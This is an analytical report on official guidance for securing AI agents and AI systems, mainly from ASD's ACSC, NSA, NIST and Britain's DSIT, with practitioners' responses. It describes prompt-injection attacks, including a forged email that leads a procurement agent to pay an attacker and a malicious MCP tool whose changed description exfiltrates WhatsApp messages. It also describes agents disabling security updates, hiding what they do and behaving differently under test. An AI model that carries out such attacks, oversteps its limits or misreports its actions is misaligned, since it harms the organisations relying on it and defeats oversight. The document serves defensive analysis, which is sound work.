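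An organisation would need different controls against an attacker who has stolen a token and one who has tricked the agent. Quick token expiry helps against theft but not against trickery, because the tricked agent can obtain a fresh token under its own name. Mutual authentication would correctly confirm that the message came from the delivery tool, and a central permission check would correctly find that the procurement agent is allowed to approve payments, so neither would stop the attack.

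Two restrictions would work in both cases. The organisation could bar the agent from changing a supplier's bank details, or the payment system could hold any payment to a new account until a person confirms it. Finance departments already apply rules like these to employees.

The scenario therefore supports both David C and the critics. Five or six of the seven failures are ordinary, and ordinary restrictions would have limited the loss. But an administrator who didn't know about prompt injection might choose identity controls instead, which look just as sensible but would let the tricked agent pay the attacker.

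### Advice an organisation can follow now

The most usable advice is about identity. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell developers to give every agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. They say the organisation should keep a trusted registry that ties each identity to its authorised roles, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. It should also periodically compare the registry with the agents that are actually running.

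An auditor can test this by starting an unregistered agent and checking whether the company's systems block it. The periodic comparison may also uncover agents that a department set up for a trial and forgot. The security team can learn from a registry how many agents the company has, but not whether they are behaving well.

In the appendix, the agencies also recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete. If an agent's permanent key ends up in a log file, a thief can use it for as long as the leak goes unnoticed, but a token that lasts 15 minutes will probably have expired before anyone finds it.

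The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when the agent needs human approval. An attacker who can persuade an agent to make a payment can probably also persuade it that the payment is routine. A developer could build the rule into the payment system, so that any payment above, say, £5,000 needs a person's confirmation, whatever the agent concludes. The agencies don't suggest a sum, but most companies already have spending limits for their staff.

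Several other recommendations are precise enough to implement:

- An agent must not change its own privileges, and any authority it passes to another agent needs an expiry time and a record of who granted it.
- Agents may use only approved tools, in approved versions.
- Software holds any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
- Agents run in areas of the network from which they cannot write to the logs.

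Either of the last two would have frustrated the insider who asked the patching agent to clean up the firewall logs.

Nearly all of this guidance is conventional, and organisations can use it largely because ordinary code can enforce each rule outside the model. An organisation still has to decide which actions count as high-impact, but it can write that decision down and test whether the system follows it.

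### Advice without a method or a threshold

Other recommendations describe a result that nobody knows how to guarantee. One is to validate context so that the system "correctly interprets intent" before it acts. A developer could have the agent restate each task and ask the user to confirm it, which would catch some misunderstandings. But an agent told to "maximise uptime" could restate that task perfectly and still disable security updates to achieve it.

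The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. This may catch mistakes, but the second agent is normally another language model. If it reads the same malicious text as the first, the attacker could mislead both.

The agencies also propose requiring several agents to approve actions of moderate importance, and a person as well when the stakes are high. Suppose a malicious sentence has a 5% chance of fooling any one agent. If three agents erred independently, it would fool all three with probability $0.05^3$, or once in 8,000 attempts. If all three run the same model, whatever fools one will often fool the others, and the true figure could be close to one in 20. The agencies don't recommend using different models or giving each agent different information.

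To monitor *goal drift*, operators should compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. This is easy if the objective is a written instruction, because a hash will reveal any edit. However, the uptime agent's instruction hasn't changed, so the comparison won't detect a problem. An explicit rule against disabling updates would work better, and the agencies recommend such "do-not-do" rules, but they only cover shortcuts that somebody has foreseen.

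Interpretability tools are meant to show why a model produced an output, for example by examining the calculations inside it. The agencies advise developers and vendors to use these tools to observe the reasoning behind an agent's decisions, but they don't name a tool or say what an adequate explanation would contain. A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model usually can't see those calculations. It can read the reasoning the agent writes out, but the agencies warn that agents may misrepresent what they are doing.

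The agencies also recommend comparing an agent's stated plan with its actions, which is more practical. If the plan is to read three invoices and the agent then opens the payroll file, software can flag the difference without any information about the model's internal reasoning. The comparison won't catch a malicious action that is in the stated plan.

The agencies recommend lowering an agent's trust score after an anomaly, but they don't specify a starting score, the size of the reduction, or the score at which an agent should lose access. A company could choose its own numbers, but it would have little basis for them until it had seen many agents fail.

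### Whether tests can show that an agent is safe

The agencies write that current evaluation methods can miss critical problems, which makes it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agents' security. They ask researchers to develop better methods and more realistic test data, and to share their results.

This admission weakens their advice to introduce agents in phases and use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's access. If evaluation can't reliably validate an agent, the company has no firm basis for moving it to the next phase.

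Suppose a company gives an agent 300 test purchases and it makes no serious mistakes. If $p$ is the chance of a serious mistake on each purchase, the largest value of $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, comes from:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

An agent with a perfect test record could still make serious mistakes about 1% of the time, or about 100 in a year of 10,000 purchases.

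Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the tests are a fair sample of real work. An attacker will look for the rare wording that works rather than pick a purchase at random. An agent may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The agencies suggest varying the timing of tests, the tools available and the presence of other agents, which should make the sample more realistic. They don't suggest how many tests to run or what failure rate to accept.

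Tests are better evidence for reducing an agent's access than for extending it. One unauthorised payment in a test is enough reason to stop an agent from making payments, but considerable doubt remains even after hundreds of correct ones. This doubt supports the agencies' advice to design for reversibility, because a company that can cancel an agent's actions within a day has less need to know exactly how often the agent fails.

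### Ordinary IT that needs unfamiliar analysis

ASD's ACSC and its partners treat agents as ordinary IT systems, but also write that agents introduce risks beyond those of traditional software and that examining a system one component at a time is not enough. The NSA (2026) announced their document as a guide to the "unique risks" of agents.

The proposed remedy is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts begin with a loss the organisation wants to prevent, such as a payment to a criminal. They then map who controls what. In this example, managers set the procurement agent's limits, the agent sends instructions to the payment system, and managers receive logs and alerts. Finally, the analysts ask when each instruction would be dangerous. An instruction to approve a payment, for example, is dangerous if the supplier's bank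 details have changed and nobody has confirmed the change.

The analysts look for causes only after that. A compromised tool, a forged email or a mistake by the agent could each lead to the same payment, even if every component worked as its developer intended. A hold on payments to new accounts would prevent the loss in each case, so the company doesn't have to predict which cause will occur.

STPA is older than language model agents, and engineers can use it on systems without AI. Under the replacement test, it makes sense for a web application but was never standard advice for one. So "new analysis" mostly means a safety engineering method that many security teams haven't used before, and using it is compatible with treating agents as IT systems.

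The agencies' claim that the distinction between AI and non-AI security risks "increasingly disappears" is harder to reconcile with their other claims. It fits the procurement scenario, where a single attack runs through tools, tokens and a language model, but not the case of the agent that disables updates, where there is no intruder to detect and no stolen password to cancel. The agencies also concede that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for agents. An organisation can sensibly make its existing security team responsible for its agents, as long as it doesn't expect that team's existing checks to cover them.

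### Low-risk tasks in critical places

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks also conflicts with current practice. They write in the opening paragraph of the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. CISA (2026) makes a similar observation early in its announcement.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. A power station could use an agent to sort maintenance reports, which might be a low-risk task even though the site is high-risk. But an agent assigned only to sort reports can do damage if it can also write to the control system, or if engineers skip the reports it ranks last. Organisations would therefore have to judge the agent's access and how people use its output, as well as the task itself.

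The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They don't say where low risk ends, so two companies could classify the same agent's actions differently and both believe they were following the advice.

Much of the document would be unnecessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk tasks, as the agencies advise. The agencies recommend special credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones, but an agent confined to low-risk tasks shouldn't be taking such actions. The agents in their examples also go beyond low-risk tasks, approving payments, managing customer accounts and installing software on company devices. In the procurement scenario, the organisation departed from the agencies' advice before the attack by letting an agent approve purchases on its own.

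Read charitably, the agencies are giving their preferred advice first and then advice for organisations that won't take it. This is reasonable, since plenty of companies will use agents for valuable work whatever the agencies recommend. But the agencies never describe the controls as a second-best option, so a manager could adopt most of the 108 bullets and conclude that the company's payment agent now meets official advice.

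The guidance is less helpful to an infrastructure operator that already relies on an agent for something important. The agencies describe how to introduce agents gradually and roll back their access after failures. They don't discuss whether such an operator should withdraw an agent that has not yet failed, or how to do so if the staff no longer know how to do the job by hand.

### Official work since May 2026

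Later American publications fill some of the gaps, especially on tools and identity. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), also published in May, examines the standard through which many agents connect to their tools. The agency compares MCP to early web protocols, which also left much of their security to whoever implemented them. Under MCP, authorisation is optional, the protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity, and a tool that a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities without further approval.

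Researchers showed why the last point matters by connecting an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The researchers used the new description to manipulate the agent into exposing WhatsApp messages without the user's approval.

In the joint guidance, the agencies recommended a list of approved tools and versions. That wouldn't necessarily stop this attack, because a remote server can change its description without changing its name or declared version. A developer could record a hash of the approved description and block the tool if the hash changed. This is an ordinary control, but the developer would first need to know that a description can act as an instruction.

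The NSA also describes more familiar cases. Users of a GitHub tool gave it blanket access to their accounts, so a malicious tool could copy private code into a public repository. A program for testing MCP servers accepted unverified input and let attackers run code, until its developers fixed the flaw. The agency presents this flaw as a well-known weakness returning in new software.

The NSA also contradicts the "ordinary IT" view more openly than the joint guidance does. It writes that established defences "do not adequately address" some risks of agentic systems, such as agents picking up new tools while running or trusting one another's output without checking it. Yet it says developers can implement most of its recommendations with standard tools, including sandboxes and firewalls. It advises organisations to choose MCP projects that are still maintained, review their code strictly and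 run them locally where possible.

NIST has concentrated on identity, through a project that predates the joint guidance. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In August, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo wrote in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post produced by the project, that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. For instance, when people lend agents their own passwords, nobody can tell from the records whether the person or the agent made a transaction.

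Fisher and Galluzzo are more specific about remedies than the joint guidance. They name OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, two existing standards that companies can use to identify agents and control what they may do. Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes a stolen token much less useful, because whoever presents it must also prove possession of a separate cryptographic key. They also point to Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program ask for a narrowly defined right instead of general access to a service. In the procurement example, the agent could request permission to pay one invoice, up to a stated amount, to one account.

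These standards would help most companies more than another reminder about least privilege, but they don't cover every case. Fisher and Galluzzo say that online businesses may struggle to tell a customer from the customer's agent, and that work on a standard for this is at an early stage.

They also identify a weakness in human approval, on which ASD's ACSC and its partners rely heavily. People who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending an employee repeated login requests until the employee accepts one.

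The joint guidance could produce a lot of approval requests. It lists "network egress", meaning data leaving the network, among the actions that may need a person's approval. An agent that consults 200 web pages a day sends out at least 200 web requests. If each took 20 seconds to approve, a person would spend more than an hour a day on them and would probably stop paying attention well before the end. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one possible solution, where a person approves a set of actions in advance instead of each action as it comes up. But a plan broad enough to avoid interruptions may also allow actions that an attacker could use.

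NIST continued this work in September, when it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines apply to far more than agents. The second post in the identity series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

The October playbook by NIST, NSA and CISA covers the behaviour risks. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The tricked procurement agent wouldn't qualify, since an attacker told it what to do. The agent that disabled security updates would qualify if its operator's policy required them. If the system had blocked the attempt, the event could count as a near-miss.

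The term "control incident" gives organisations a name for failures that don't fit the usual definition of a cyber security incident, in which a computer system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. The two kinds of incident may be hard to tell apart at first. An operator who finds that an agent has copied confidential files won't know whether the agent acted without instructions until somebody has checked everything it read for hidden ones.

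NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. NIST had warned in August that an agent with strictly limited permissions might find a forgotten password and use it to gain more permissions. Companies don't normally have to protect their networks from software they run themselves, such as an accounting program. If agents behave this way, an unpatched server deep inside the network becomes more dangerous, and Lai and Spring's advice to fix ordinary weaknesses first becomes more important.

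The playbook is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although it says that some of it may suit companies that deploy such agents. A firm that buys a procurement agent still depends mostly on the May guidance.

Official advice on responsibility is also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a workshop held in May. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on incident response and clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. This is needed for cases like the procurement agent, where one company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third supplied the delivery tool, while the customer set the permissions. The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies, but a customer's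 internal policy doesn't bind the other three companies.

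## What practitioners could use and what they found vague

A recommendation is usable if it specifies who must act, what they must do, and how someone else could check that they did it. "The web team installs critical updates within 14 days" specifies all three, since an auditor can compare the date an update was released with the date it was installed, while "Keep your systems secure" specifies none.

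Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted a code of practice from the 2023 guidelines and asked practitioners to comment on it between May and August 2024, in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The final version, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), is voluntary like the guidelines but reads more like a standard, because it states who is mainly responsible for each principle and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

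### What 123 respondents thought

DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) covers 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question, 80% supported the plan to write a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard. Between 83% and 90% supported each of the draft code's 12 principles.

The question about detail is more informative, because a principle called "Secure your infrastructure" is easy to support. Of the 107 people and organisations who answered it, 45% thought the draft gave enough detail to improve security, 32% thought it didn't, and 23% didn't know. DSIT called this a majority in favour, but 45% is less than half. Forty-eight of the respondents who thought there was enough detail added comments, and their most common request was for sub-provisions and guidance on implementation.

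The percentages need some care, because respondents chose to take part and each response counted once. A reply from techUK, a trade association with more than 1,000 member companies, had the same weight as an individual's. Respondents were also judging a draft that nobody had yet put into practice, so their answers can't show whether it would prevent break-ins. The answers also don't show what it would cost, because very few respondents gave figures, although 62% of 65 organisations expected financial or other effects.

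### Too familiar, too vague and too much paperwork

techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) makes the critics' case about repetition in its plainest form, calling the overlap between secure AI and secure software "total". Most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to apply existing standards to AI and add specific controls where those fell short. They named provisions that would suit any software, including the one on incident management plans.

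techUK's members include AI developers, who would have to do much of the work, so they have a reason to prefer fewer codes. But Steve Sands, who chairs the information security group at BCS, the professional body for computing, agreed with part of the argument. In Penketh (2024), in *BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT’s submission to the Department for Science*, he says that established frameworks will handle much of the work, though not all of it. Sands also wanted the code to be mandatory, so he was hardly trying to spare companies the effort.

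Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards on the same BCS panel, was more worried about what the draft left out. An administrator can look up an accepted secure configuration for a Windows server, but Smith said nothing comparable existed for machine-learning models, even types that are decades old. He proposed a new principle, "secure your model", which could include levels of hardening. DSIT did add a thirteenth principle, but it covers the disposal and transfer of models and data.

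techUK's members also found the draft vague. It told developers to treat a "major" update as a new model and test it again, without defining "major". It had no case studies, and it was unclear how anyone would assess whether a company was following it.

Yet some members thought the draft demanded too much. One objected to requiring developers to write down attackers' possible motives and routes of attack, and another to requiring an audit trail of a model's design. Others considered detailed records of data, models and prompts essential. Requiring a document makes a provision easier to check but creates work, so DSIT could not satisfy everybody. It kept the code short and commissioned a separate implementation guide.

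Some of the complaints led to clearer text. The draft listed cryptographic hashes among the things to document, and a techUK member asked what they were for. The final code tells developers to release hashes for any model components they make available, so that recipients can verify the components.

Some respondents found the draft's testing requirements too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. DSIT cut the requirements back. The final code requires testing before deployment and recommends independent testers with relevant skills, but doesn't specify which attacks they should try.

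### Which provisions pass the test

The table applies the definition of "usable" to six provisions of the final code. The judgements are original, not DSIT's.

| Provision | Who acts | Is the action clear? | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Developers and operators | Yes | Yes, by looking for the policy |
| Release hashes for model components | Developers | Yes | Yes, by recalculating them |
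| Record the source and date of public training data | Developers | Yes | Yes, by asking for the record |
| Retest after a major update | Developers | Partly, since "major" is undefined | Only if the company has defined "major" |
| Apply controls in line with cost and the company's tolerance for risk | Operators | No, the company chooses | Only against the company's own limits |
| Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks | Developers and operators | No method | No threshold |

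The policy on vulnerabilities is generic. It passes the replacement test with only the name of the system changed, and techUK singled out the draft version as neither specific to AI nor about development. It is also among the easiest provisions to follow. The provision on adversarial attacks is specific to AI, but no developer could honestly claim to have met it in full, because even the best image classifiers still misclassify about a quarter of attacked images in a common benchmark.

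The provision on training data shows that advice can be both AI-specific and usable. DSIT recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. These records don't prevent poisoning, but they help developers act on warnings from others. If researchers discover that an attacker controlled a website between 3 May and 20 June, a developer can search the records and find out within minutes whether the training data includes pages collected from that site between those dates.

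### From a guideline to a chatbot

The implementation guide's effect is clearest in the advice on threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, how, and with what result. The 2023 guidelines recommend a holistic process for assessing threats, including AI-specific ones, and documenting the decisions, but the team has to find out for itself what those threats are.

The code is more definite. Developers and operators "shall" analyse threats and manage risks, and they have to repeat the process when they change a setting. The analysis should cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). All three examples concern training data, which a business that rents a language model from another company doesn't control. Such a business should probably worry more about prompt injection,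 which this principle doesn't mention.

The guide fills the gap. DSIT commissioned it from a security architect at the IT company Kainos, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, works through every provision for four kinds of system, one of them a chatbot built on another company's model. For threat modelling, the chatbot's developers would take roughly these steps:

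1. Map how data moves through the application, and list both conventional threats and those specific to language models. OWASP and MITRE publish catalogues to work from.
2. Include functions that nobody plans to use. If the model accepts images but the chatbot needs only text, consider what an attacker could do by sending it a picture, then block image input.
3. Record the likelihood and severity of each threat, with a standard countermeasure.
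4. Rank the threats for the particular use. Indirect prompt injection is a high risk if the application helps with recruitment.
5. Tell the operators about any threat that remains. If the chatbot summarises documents, they may need to check PDFs for hidden instructions.
6. Review the threat model formally before each major deployment, and assess the risks again after changes such as a new feedback form.

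A developer who had never heard of prompt injection could start from this list. An auditor could ask for the threat model, check whether it mentions images, and try sending one. The list's second step is especially good because it applies an old rule, switching off what you don't need, to a rented model, where a team might otherwise miss it.

The guide also usefully shows when no action is needed. For example, the code recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this would help security. Sotiropoulos says the chatbot requires no action on this point because another company runs the model and the existing logs are sufficient.

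But making the code less prescriptive also made it harder to audit. The requirement to write down attackers' motives and routes had been one of the easiest in the draft to check, because an auditor only had to see whether the document existed. DSIT moved that material to the guide, whose examples are optional. Companies can meet the code in other ways, so an auditor can't insist on any particular document from the guide.

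### Where worked examples mislead

Detailed advice is easier to get wrong than vague advice. Sotiropoulos rates indirect prompt injection as a low risk when a chatbot summarises internal documentation, which is reasonable if only trusted staff can write the documents. But Microsoft 365 Copilot also worked with a company's internal material, and the EchoLeak attack succeeded because that material included an outsider's email. A team that copied the "low" rating for a similar assistant would seriously underestimate the risk.

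Elsewhere, the guide suggests input validation "to prevent prompt injection attacks". David C of the NCSC explained later in 2025 why developers shouldn't expect input validation to prevent them. The guide also contradicts itself, since its threat modelling example treats prompt injection as a risk that can remain after the developers have finished.

To protect privacy, Sotiropoulos recommends that the chatbot's operators log details such as times and session numbers, and avoid keeping full prompts and answers unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting. If a hidden instruction later causes a leak, those details may show when it happened but not what the model read. A company could keep the full text briefly under tight access controls, but it would have to work out that compromise without help from the guide.

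Some examples are unfinished. The fraud detection example gives the retention period for transaction logs as "X years per financial regulations". The guide also suggests retesting a chatbot's guardrails after a switch to a "new major version" of its language model. This helps a little but still relies on the word techUK wanted defined.

Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* (2025) is favourable overall. The law firm found the example controls detailed enough to implement and saw a move from "what is needed" towards how to achieve it. But it expected the controls to be difficult for start-ups, and warned from experience that an organisation can comply fully with a standard and still have poor security. That is more likely when compliance and security are paid for from the same budget. Mishcon de Reya makes its money advising companies, and it wrote the review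 ten days after the guide came out, too early to know how companies had got on with it.

### Buyers without specialists

Councils have a different problem from techUK's members because they are customers. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents English councils, answered the consultation jointly with two public-sector technology groups. According to LGA's *AI*, 63% of councils in its survey bought AI from outside suppliers and 26% developed tools themselves, often by customising a commercial product.

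Many councils lacked staff who could judge what they were buying. In the LGA survey, 72% felt not very or not at all ready in workforce skills, and 68% felt the same about their data, while 53% felt very or fairly ready in technology. The LGA gives these percentages without the number of councils that replied. The ratings are self-assessments from 2024 or earlier, and a council that feels ready may still not recognise a prompt injection.

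Only 18% had a policy or contract clause that required suppliers to declare their use of AI. The code's requirement that operators keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets is clear and easy to check, but a council can't list an AI component that its payroll supplier has added without telling it. The first useful step for such a council is to add a clause to its contracts that requires suppliers to declare AI.

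The LGA described the existing codes and standards as "cluttered and confusing" and asked for one standard that councils could use with software suppliers. A large security team can compare the AI code with the separate codes on software and governance and remove duplicate requirements, but a district council with fewer than 500 staff may have nobody to do this. Nicola Martin, who chairs the BCS software testing group, said that small companies often have no internal auditor or technical expert, and may ignore a voluntary code because they think it slows them down.

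Better wording won't solve a shortage of staff. The accountancy body ACCA supported a code based on principles because nobody can foresee every use of AI, but its *Consultation* argues that standards and frameworks won't have an impact unless staff learn about the risks. ACCA has an interest in that conclusion, since it trains accountants and wanted more flexible public funding for courses, but the councils' figures support it. In its response, DSIT pointed to the new guide, existing cyber skills programmes, and a study that found many British companies selling relevant security services, though these services won't help councils that can't afford them.

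### Who checks the supplier

Councils also wanted independent assessors, because they didn't think a supplier's own assurance was enough. The guide advises a chatbot's developers to ask their cloud and model providers for evidence that they follow the code. A provider could reply with a letter saying that it does, and a small customer would have little means of checking the claim.

Sotiropoulos leaves out how to verify that a company has met each provision, because standards bodies have a separate process for that. Many of the examples are easy to check, but the guide sets no common pass mark, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same chatbot meets a provision.

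The code has since become the basis of an international standard. In January 2026 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) announced EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI (2026) presents AI as a distinct challenge that traditional software did not pose. Wired-Gov reported that the document on assessing conformity was still in development at that point. Until assessors have agreed tests, a buyer can write the standard into a contract but will struggle to prove that a supplier has broken it.

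### Reactions to the agent guidance

Published reactions to the 2026 agent guidance are weaker evidence than the British consultation, because several come from firms that sell advice. Mayer Brown and Forrester, for example, interpreted the guidance but did not report what happened when a security team applied it.

Still, Forrester's complaint about the missing "how" has some support from Britain, where respondents asked for the same kind of help with a different document. Those respondents included councils, which had no framework to sell.

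The British guide, which is more than a year older than the agent guidance, contains a step that organisations could use for agents. For a chatbot that can operate other systems, Sotiropoulos suggests listing every proposed connection with its permissions, then asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. The developers should also consider what would happen if the chatbot used them in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose.

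The procurement agent's list might consist of reading suppliers' emails, changing bank details and approving payments. Each permission has an obvious business purpose, but together they would let one forged email redirect a payment. The specialist could recommend removing the permission to change bank details, and an auditor could then try to change a supplier's details through the agent and confirm that the attempt fails. A small company could do this in an afternoon if it knew a specialist to ask.
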